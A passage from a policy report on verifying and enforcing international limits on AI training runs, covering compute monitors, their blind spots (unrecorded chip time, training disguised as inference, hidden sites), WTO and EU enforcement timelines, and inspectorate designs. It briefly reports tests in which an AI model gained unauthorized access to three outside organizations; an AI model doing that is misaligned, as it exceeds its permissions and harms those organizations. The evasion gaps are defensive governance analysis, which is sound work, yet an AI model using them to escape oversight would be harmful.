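The total number of entries hardly matters, so the monitor would not need a second data centre to check the first. However, results can differ even when the operator is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of a sum can change its result. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. An AI chip does such sums billions of times, in an order that can vary. The monitor has to allow for small differences without leaving the operator room to hide something in them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's report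 on a meeting of more than 100 specialists, a team has built a prototype that overcomes this problem.

Sampling also covers only the work the operator chose to record. Suppose the records of a site with 10,000 H100s cover 70% of its chips' working time. By the earlier arithmetic, the chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in the unrecorded 30% over 100 days, and every recorded job could still pass its check. A monitor therefore has to compare the records with the site's total capacity, and a power meter could help with that.

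### Limits on what the chips can do

An inspector could make training impractical, rather than detect it, by limiting the speed of connections between small groups of chips. Training needs constant, heavy traffic between chips, while inference can often run in small groups that exchange little with one another, so the limit would leave most inference unaffected. But Rahman's figures for distributed training suggest that slow connections would make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP perhaps three times as expensive but still possible.

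Another proposal is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. A model being trained changes constantly, so a wipe would destroy the latest version before the operator could copy all of it elsewhere. An inference site could simply reload its model, which doesn't change. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways round such measures, if they could do so at all. That guess leaves out rapid research by AI systems, but the start of such research might well be why governments want these measures.

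The AViD report mentions a related idea from Mauricio Baker, who also worked on the power meter. A monitor would request proof of what is in the chips' memory, or that it has been erased, and use that proof to determine what a data centre is doing. The method might avoid the need to replace existing equipment.

### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

Some recent chips can sign a statement about which software and model they have loaded. The monitor then has to trust the manufacturer, which designs the chip and manages its secret keys. According to the AViD report, these features give limited protection against an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip, and they are not yet practical for the largest models. It describes them as unlikely to be enough on their own against a government that controls the building.

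A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of a trusted chip to let an operator prove that it performed a particular computation without revealing the model. Such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more time than the inference they covered, but they have been getting faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Companies have their own reasons to want this, because it would also reveal whether an attacker had secretly swapped the model.

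Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would have the same gap as recomputation, since a proof about one response doesn't show what the neighbouring chips were doing.

### Auditing the whole company

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips requires accounting for all of a company's computing, because otherwise the company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures.

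In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe accounts in which a company would log the chip-hours, model and purpose of every job. They concede that the basic version would not hold up against a company with a strong motive to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

That would be good enough to show whether a company had cut its research from two-thirds of its computing to a fifth, but not to rule out a single training run. For an owner with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

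### Inference only, or training as well?

Researchers disagree about which kind of verification to develop first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification would establish that the monitored chips only run permitted models, which could support a complete pause in training. Training verification would check that any training that continues stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

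The reasons for starting with inference are mainly practical. Under a complete pause, any training is a violation, so a monitor doesn't need to measure its size or examine its data. Recomputation also suits inference, which consists of many short tasks that a monitor can sample separately. Companies already want some of the same tools for security. Lui notes that the AI 2040 verification plan recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later.

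Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into these tools, but does not dispute that they are useful. Inference-only verification is valuable mainly if governments agree to stop training. They may agree only to limit it, and a monitor would then have to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one, which the power tracker cannot do.

Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from permitted work. In some forms of training, a model produces large numbers of attempts at a task, and the developer then trains it on the results. Producing the attempts is inference, so a site could pass every check while supplying material for a training run elsewhere. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that models increasingly gain ability after training, for example by doing more computation for each answer. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling inference and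 found none adequate against a highly capable government running its own models, although fifteen already have a commercial basis.

The choice matters because none of this is ready for use between rival governments. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, data centres could reopen to serve customers under inference-only verification, and could also develop new models under training verification.

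Current laws permit training above the threshold as long as the developer meets its reporting duties, so what a monitor has to check depends on what the operator has declared. If a site has declared only inference, signs of a large training run are enough to justify an investigation. If it has declared a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the monitor has to measure the run's size, which still depends largely on the operator's records.

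## What happens after a violation is reported?

After a meter or an employee exposes an undeclared training run, somebody has to act on it, and that could take a long time, as it can with trade complaints. Those complaints can go from a committee to a panel of judges and then to retaliation, though few get beyond the committee.

### From complaint to retaliation

Holzer (2018) reports in *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes* that governments involved in a specific trade concern about a technical regulation often meet privately just before the committee does, and the complaint comes off the agenda if they settle it. Otherwise, their delegates read prepared statements to each other, and other governments may join in.

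This stage has no deadline. Members discussed the EU's chemicals law, REACH, at 37 meetings over 14 years. A complaint about import restrictions linked to mad cow disease had come up 53 times in the food-safety committee since 2004, according to Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025).

By the end of 2017, only 15 of the 548 concerns about technical regulations had led to legal disputes. Holzer found that long discussions were no more likely than short ones to lead to a dispute. The outcome depended more on whether the regulating government had any room to compromise. Indonesia began a legal dispute over an American ban on clove cigarettes after just two rounds of discussion, because the United States had made clear that it would not lift the ban.

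A legal dispute does have deadlines, which Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020), in *Informing WTO Reform*, and the Cato Institute (2019) set out:

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Consultations between the governments | 60 days before the complainant can request a panel |
| Request for a panel | 10 days' notice, and the accused government can block it once |
| Choice of panel members | 20 days, after which either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them |
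| Panel proceedings | 6 months, or 9 if the panel needs longer |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 if the judges need longer |

If every stage takes the full time allowed, a ruling takes 11 to 15 months, plus the wait for a second meeting if the accused government blocks the first request. Real cases often take longer. Hoekman and colleagues note that panels overrun their deadlines by more than the appeal judges do, and *Busier than ever* (2018) attributes growing delays to more complex cases and a shortage of staff.

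A government that loses gets a "reasonable period" to change its measure. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, another panel decides. The complainant can retaliate only after that, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. An arbitrator limits the retaliation to roughly the value of the trade benefits the complainant has lost, and the retaliation must end once the loser complies.

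Retaliation is a weak threat from a small country. Antigua and Barbuda won a gambling case against the United States and the right to retaliate by up to $21 million, but Holzer says it lacked the trading power to make retaliation work. Litigation is also expensive. Holzer quotes estimates that starting a dispute costs $500,000 on average and that legal fees can reach $10 million.

### A court without an appeal stage

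The final stage has not worked since December 2019. The United States had blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, and as judges' terms expired, the body no longer had enough members to hear an appeal. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing, because the appeal cannot be heard.

In 2020 the EU, China and 20 other WTO members agreed on an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between them. It does not cover disputes with governments that have not joined. Talks on reforming the WTO made no real progress in the weeks after the 2026 summer break, according to Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026).

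Governments still bring cases, though fewer than they once did. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) counts 13 new disputes in 2025 and 10 in 2024. *Dispute settlement* (2019), a chapter of a WTO annual report, counts 38 in 2018. But there were only 17 in 2017, when the Appellate Body was still working, so its later collapse may not explain the whole decline.

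### How many complaints end in a solution?

The WTO's Council for Trade in Goods hears complaints about many kinds of trade measure, and in July 2025 it decided to record which complaints members had resolved. The Secretariat's first report, that November, found that nearly half had been fully or partly resolved, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns, how to improve notifications* (2025). Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* put the number at 108 in May 2026, still about half. By 30 October 2026 it had fallen to 85 of 241, or 35%.

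At least 23 concerns lost their resolved status, though the barriers had probably not come back. The WTO explains that the Secretariat now relies only on the complaining member's reports to decide whether a concern is resolved, as other committees do. The earlier counts must therefore have included some concerns that the complaining member had not itself reported as resolved.

The new method is harder for an accused government to exploit, because the government can no longer declare its own problem solved. But the method probably understates the number of solutions, because the remaining 156 concerns include those whose complainants never reported back. It counts only 46 concerns, or 19% of the total, as fully resolved.

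Evidence from the other committees is less complete. In the committee on technical regulations, members did not report outcomes when Holzer was writing. Holzer cites an estimate that roughly half of "serious" concerns, meaning those raised at three or more meetings, had been resolved, but this was inferred from their disappearance from the agenda. Exporters may have adapted to some of those regulations, and other complaints came back, including one about Chinese rules on medical devices that returned after six years. At the November 2026 meeting, members discussed 79 concerns, and the WTO recorded positive developments in three earlier ones.

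Members of the food-safety committee do report solutions, and Holzer puts the rate at about 40%. According to Food Safety News, they discussed a record 80 concerns in 2024 and reported 41 as resolved, though the 41 may include concerns that nobody raised that year.

Cassehgari Posada and colleagues found that concerns raised while a regulation was still a draft were less likely to become disputes than concerns about regulations already in force. Officials can change a draft before companies have paid to comply, and without admitting that they broke a rule. Chile, for example, altered its planned warning labels for unhealthy food and gave companies several years to adjust. The finding doesn't prove that early complaints prevent disputes, since governments that publish their drafts may be more cooperative anyway.

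### Does publicity change behaviour?

Because few committee discussions lead to disputes, Holzer concludes that the discussions are effective. This is weak evidence, since a government may also drop a complaint because it cannot afford to litigate. A better test would compare measures that a monitor exposed with similar measures that it did not. We found no study that does this.

OECD's *Sanitary and phytosanitary approval procedures* found that countries with a current concern about approval procedures for food, plants or animals trade 26% less with each other than countries with no concern at all. This suggests that governments complain about barriers that matter, but it isn't evidence that complaining removes them.

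Publicity does not stop a determined government. The WTO began publishing its monitoring reports more than 15 years before the year to mid-October 2025, when new tariffs and other import measures affected $2,640 billion of trade. According to the WTO, that was 11.1% of world imports and over four times the previous year's figure, and most of it came from specific developments since early 2025. Monitoring may have restrained other governments, but nobody knows what they would have done without it.

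The individual successes involved more than publicity. India repeatedly changed and postponed its certification rules for tyres after members complained at 33 meetings. But Holzer credits private talks with much of the progress, and the complaint was still open after 12 years. Chile was under pressure from large food companies that threatened to sue.

Exposing an undeclared training run would probably work in a similar way, by giving other people a reason to act. A developer that sells access to its models could lose customers, investors and chip suppliers, though a military project has no customers to lose.

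### A 100-day run on a trade timetable

Trade remedies apply to future trade. The losing government withdraws its measure, and goods start moving again. But a developer needs to evade enforcement for only one training run, because the finished model remains after the run has stopped.

Suppose that 29,000 H100s begin a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a foreign government discovers it and complains on day 10. If the case followed the WTO's timetable, with 30 days between the two meetings on the panel request, it would go like this:

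| Day | The complaint | The training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Complainant requests consultations | Passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold |
| 70 | Complainant can request a panel | 70% complete |
| 80 | Accused government blocks the request | 80% complete |
| 100 | No panel yet | Finished |
| 110 | Second meeting sets up the panel | Owner can use and copy the model |
| 130 | Panel members appointed | |
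| 310–400 | Panel reports | |
| 370–490 | Appeal ends, if anyone can hear it | |

The training run would be over before judges were appointed to the case. A committee might be no quicker. The food-safety committee met in November 2025 and then in March 2026, so a 100-day run could have started and finished between meetings.

A monitor would have more time with some runs. An operator that spreads a run across small hidden sites might need two years to finish it, and even an appeal could be over before then. But those are the runs a monitor is least likely to discover early.

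Even a successful order to stop would not undo the training already done. If officials halted the run on day 70, its owner would still have a model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The owner could also resume the run elsewhere unless officials secured every saved copy of the model.

The EU's rule on draft technical regulations seems a better model than a WTO dispute because it makes a government wait before acting. Developers could likewise announce a large run before starting it and wait for objections. A three-month wait would nearly double the length of a 100-day run, so the period would have to be much shorter. An operator hiding a run would not announce it, but officials could then order the run stopped for lack of notice, without first showing that it was dangerous.

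### What the EU can do

The European Union has faster procedures than the WTO, but it designed them for companies that put models on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce its risks and impose fines. *Article 93* of the AI Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions fail.

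The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Officials can ask for a model's parameters and source code, and for access to the computers that host it. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a violation, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it formally opens a case.

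The regulation does not mention halting a training run. Its list of interim measures is open-ended, so the Commission might try to order a halt, but a developer could reply that the AI Act does not cover a model it is still researching.

The Commission's first major cases may test that argument. They arose in summer 2026 from the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and from tests in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

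Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

These cases concern how the companies contained their models and assessed the risks, not whether they declared their training runs, but they are still useful evidence of how quickly the Commission acts. The companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so nobody had to detect them. Yet 126 days after its powers took effect, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company. A 100-day training run that began the day those powers took effect would have been finished for almost four weeks by then.

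### Once the model exists

A government facing trade retaliation can end it by withdrawing the offending measure, but the owner of an undeclared model cannot end a penalty by deleting the model, because other governments cannot be sure that every copy is gone. Penalties therefore have to punish the owner for the past run, limit what the owner does next, or both.

Fines could deter companies if they were large enough:

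smallest deterrent fine = gain from the violation ÷ chance of being caught and fined

If a secret model is worth $1 billion to its developer and the chance of being fined is 50%, the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter the developer. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so only a company with turnover above about $67 billion could be fined that much. For a new company with no sales, the maximum would be €15 million, roughly half the cost of the hardware in Rahman's example of a distributed run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

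Governments could also ban chip sales to the owner. If the owner's stock of chips would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, a one-year ban would leave it with about 38% of the chips it would have had. That would hold back its next large run, unless smugglers made up the difference, but the owner could still use the finished model on the chips it already has. A ban on selling access to the model would not stop the owner from using it itself.

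The remaining options against a government are mostly sanctions, such as a ban on importing its products. Other governments would need to agree on when to lift them, or the offender would gain nothing by cooperating. We suggest lifting them in return for steps the offender can still take, such as admitting inspectors or handing over the records of the run. An agreement that limits total training could also subtract the undeclared computation from the offender's future allowance. An operator that secretly used 10²⁶ FLOP would then have to give up at least that much later, though it would keep its early lead.

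### Correcting a false accusation

The EU gives an accused company several chances to defend itself. The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents they mention, with confidential passages removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the case file's documents unredacted. If the Commission finds no grounds for a penalty, it must formally close the case. If it imposes a fine, the European Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

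These safeguards may come too late for a company under an interim order, and the regulation provides no compensation for a mistaken one. If a monitor wrongly stopped 29,000 H100s for the 21 days that the company has to reply, the company would lose about 14.6 million chip-hours, worth $29 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. A monitor that can stop runs quickly should therefore have a fund to compensate companies for mistaken orders, and its orders should lapse after a few days unless it renews them.

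The WTO's new way of counting resolved concerns would be a poor model for clearing an operator's name, because if only the accuser can mark a complaint as resolved, an innocent operator depends on a rival to admit a mistake. For training runs, an independent reviewer should make that decision. The public record should also distinguish corrected violations from mistaken accusations, since both would otherwise appear as "resolved".

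## What kind of body could monitor training runs?

Some organization would have to employ an independent reviewer and the people who would write to chip owners, read the meters and choose which sites to visit. Trade monitoring offers two models, a secretariat that works for governments and an independent project that works from public evidence. Arms control offers a third, an inspectorate with the right to enter buildings. We found no source that compares all three as monitors of training runs, so the comparison is our own.

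### A secretariat or an independent monitor

A secretariat modelled on the WTO's would work from declarations by governments and operators, public records, and answers to its questions. It would depend on its members for money and its mandate, so they could obstruct it without breaking any rule. The WTO's lists of state aid ended because governments did not respond. If the United States and China stopped responding, an AI secretariat could lose most of what it was meant to monitor, because most of the leading AI developers are based in those two countries.

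The secretariat could best protect secrets by holding few of them. An operator could declare the size, dates and site of a run without sharing code or data. Governments would probably leave their military sites out of their declarations, and the secretariat could do little about it.

Epoch AI's work on chips and data centres is an early example of independent monitoring. An independent monitor can use satellite images, building permits, company accounts and leaks, and no government can veto what it publishes. It holds almost no confidential information, although its map of large computing sites might include a military one. Operators can obstruct it by building through shell companies, and governments can do so by keeping permits from the public. It cannot force anyone to allow an inspection or answer questions, so it will often find a site without learning what runs there.

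### An inspectorate

Arms control treaties show which powers trade bodies lack. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023), nuclear-armed states have told each other the number, types and locations of the weapons a treaty covered, and checked these reports with satellites and on-site inspections. A network of about 300 stations detects the sound waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 144 states let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for nuclear material they have not declared. The WTO Secretariat can do none of this, and in 1982 the GATT could not have sent inspectors to the customs post at Poitiers to time the queue.

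Inside a data centre, inspectors could count chips, attach meters and question staff. Baker and colleagues suggest also visiting during construction, to check that the building has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Some inspectors could stay permanently, like the two that the American nuclear regulator keeps at every commercial power plant. Scher and Thiergart think that joint monitoring of everything entering or leaving a data centre could be ready in under two years, probably using existing fences and cameras.

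The host government could still keep inspectors out, and a powerful ally could protect it. AMC Insights (2026) argues that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator, because they require a state that is willing to accuse it. It proposes a new inspectorate that would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and would automatically inspect when it detected anomalies in computing.

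When an alarm triggers an inspection automatically, no one has to make an accusation, but every false alarm also leads to an inspection. Of the power meters described earlier, only a tracker that pools evidence over time would raise few enough false alarms to trigger an inspection by itself, and some permitted work could still set it off.

An inspectorate would also learn the most secrets, so it would meet the most resistance. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has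 tampered with the remote monitoring. Such inspections would reveal little about a model, but they would not help find a small hidden site.

The fear of leaks has some basis. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, write that states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. They also describe how, after secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq, the agency reassured governments reluctant to share intelligence with it. It let only a few staff see the material, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general in private.

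An AI inspectorate could copy these rules, but it would have a harder job. A single idea about training can be very valuable, and an inspector can remember it after leaving. The inspectorate would also have to enter facilities in the most advanced countries. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* examines the IAEA's methods one by one as possible guides for AI, but Trager and colleagues point out that, under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons.

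### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would avoid most of these inspections by having an International AI Organization certify countries instead of companies. In one version, a certified country would license training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for every chip they bought and report customers who were training the most capable models.

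Other members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country chips. Each member might have to write these bans into its laws to keep its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, whereas a WTO counter-notification happens only if a member chooses to file one.

Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A United Nations agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, does similar audits. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They concede that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so the figures may reflect better laws rather than less crime.

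National regulators would deal with the companies and act as a "firewall" between trade secrets and the international body. This would also limit what that body could find, because it would get most of its information about a country from the regulator, which might not know about a secret run or might be helping to hide it. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence projects, on the grounds that civilian rules are more urgent and easier to agree on.

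Parts of the proposal partly answer this objection. The organization would assess both a regulator's rules and whether it could reliably enforce them. It could keep a register of chips and their owners, and governments could run their own checks on each other, as the United States does in aviation. These measures might expose a careless regulator, but they would be much less effective against a government that had ordered the secret run itself.

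### A treaty led by two rivals

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI deals with hidden sites much more directly. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Anyone planning a run between 10²² FLOP and the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ would have to report it in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

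Treaty members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and would not be allowed to enforce non-disclosure agreements against them. If credible information pointed to a secret site, the treaty's governing council could order a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

The council is the weak point because it would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it.

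The MIRI draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Twenty inspections are enough to follow up good tips but far too few for the kind of random search Parshall modelled.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having the United States and China each keep its own intelligence effort. The treaty's technical staff would pass everything they learned to both countries, so a veto would not end an investigation, and the other country might treat the veto as a sign of guilt. But this arrangement would protect everyone else's secrets poorly. A French company that reported a training run would have to let the technical staff examine its code and data under supervision, and could not count on them to keep its secrets from Washington and Beijing.

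The broader objection is that neither government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist, but reply that leaders would act if they understood the risk of human extinction. They propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of a possible agreement.

### A data centre that neither side controls

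Harack and colleagues try to reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Under their plan, rival states would jointly build and guard a data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, and use it only to check each other's records. It would work in four steps:

1. As an operator's chips work, equipment at its site produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings of characters that fix the contents of a record without revealing them.
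2. The other state receives the commitments, while the operator keeps the records.
3. The operator later sends the encrypted records to the neutral data centre, where computers confirm that they match the commitments.
4. The computers run the other state's tests on the records and release only the results.

The tests would stay hidden too, so neither side would see the other's secrets. The main objection is that the security problems of such a building have no publicly known robust solution, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge. They add that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

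Harack and colleagues reply that a building with one narrow job might be largely or completely cut off from outside networks. Each state might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if it feared an attack. This could work, but it remains a guess until someone builds a prototype and attacks it. Harack and colleagues call the question a major crux for AI verification.

The neutral data centre could expose a training run that an operator had disguised as inference at a declared site, but it could not find an undeclared site, because nobody would send it that site's records. Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence agencies to find such sites.

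### Limits built into the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building more of the controls into the hardware. Chips would have a built-in cap on computation or need a licence to keep working. A global register would track each chip from the factory, and sellers would have to check who their customers were. Challenge inspections, partly modelled on those for chemical weapons, and data reported by the chips would help verify compliance.

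Ansari objects that proposals of this kind depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as metering on the chip and cryptographic proof of what an operator has trained. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the technology is not ready and say they are setting out what a pause would require. Their plan also includes export controls and customer checks, which can start without new chips. But the operator of a hidden site would prefer old or smuggled chips, which would send the monitor no data, so the monitor would still need tips and inspections.

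### Is an AI import ban a disguised trade barrier?

The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would bring AI monitoring into trade law. Suppose a country without a certificate exports industrial pumps that an AI model trained there helped to design. Certified countries refuse the pumps, although they work exactly like pumps from elsewhere. The exporting country complains to the WTO that the ban is protectionism presented as a safety measure.

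Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that such bans would probably be legal, although they concede that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all. Their main defence is the GATT exception for measures necessary to protect life or health. To decide what is "necessary", a WTO panel weighs four things. They expect a ban to pass if it is effective and follows agreed international standards, but our own assessment is less confident:

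| What the panel weighs | How the ban might do |
|---|---|
| Importance of the aim | Well, because the aim is to prevent deaths |
| Contribution to the aim | Uncertain, because the ban puts little pressure on an operator that exports nothing |
| Restriction of trade | Badly, if the ban covers every product that AI helped to design |
| Milder alternatives | Uncertain, because the exporter could propose certifying individual companies |

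A ban that passed this test would still have to avoid arbitrary discrimination and disguised restriction. The closest precedent is *US–Shrimp*, which the Appellate Body decided in 1998. The United States admitted shrimp only from countries it certified as protecting sea turtles. The judges accepted the aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. It had shut out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. It had also negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not with others. The United States then changed its rules and made more effort to negotiate, and in 2001 the judges let the revised ban stand.

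A ban based on certifying countries could easily repeat the first mistake, because a careful AI company would lose its export market if its government had a poor regulator. The organization could let such companies apply for individual exemptions, but it would then have to inspect them itself, and the proposal was designed to avoid most such inspections.

International standards would help the defence. The WTO's agreement on technical regulations encourages governments to base their rules on such standards, partly because governments are tempted to favour their own producers. But a panel might be more suspicious if a few countries with large AI industries had written the standards and those countries' companies already met them.

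A government could also rely on the GATT's security exception, which lets it take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. However, the part most relevant to AI applies only in war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels could check whether such an emergency existed. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no such emergency.

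An appeal to a general fear of dangerous AI might fail for the same reason, but a country that had discovered a rival's secret military training run would have a stronger case. The exception also covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution could provide a firmer basis for the ban, though the United States and China can each veto such a resolution.

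Even if a panel ruled against the ban, the government defending it could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. A government using AI safety as an excuse for protectionism could do the same.

### Where diplomacy stands

Several groups called for slower or safer AI development in 2026, but none of them set up a search for undeclared runs.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools might eventually help find hidden runs, but the letter did not give anyone the authority to look for them.

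*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines American legislation that would put evaluators inside the leading AI companies and let the government block risky training. The evaluators might notice an undeclared run at a company where they worked, but the plan's main provisions do not include a search for operators unknown to the government.

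Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In September, Axios had reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents. One government might use that channel to ask about a suspicious site, but nothing announced so far provides for inspections or finding undeclared runs.

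On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. The commitments do not include looking for undeclared runs.

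UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to proposing a monitor on 23 November, when he asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His call did not include a way to find undeclared runs, but the framework could.

CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief in which the UN's Scientific Advisory Board discussed audits of computing use and licences that would require developers to register large training runs. This requirement would make an undeclared run a clear violation, but somebody would still have to find it.

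No international body has a mandate to search for undeclared training runs. The European Commission comes closest, but it may lack authority over models that developers never release. Intelligence agencies may already be looking for secret runs, but they work for their own governments and do not have to tell anyone else what they find.
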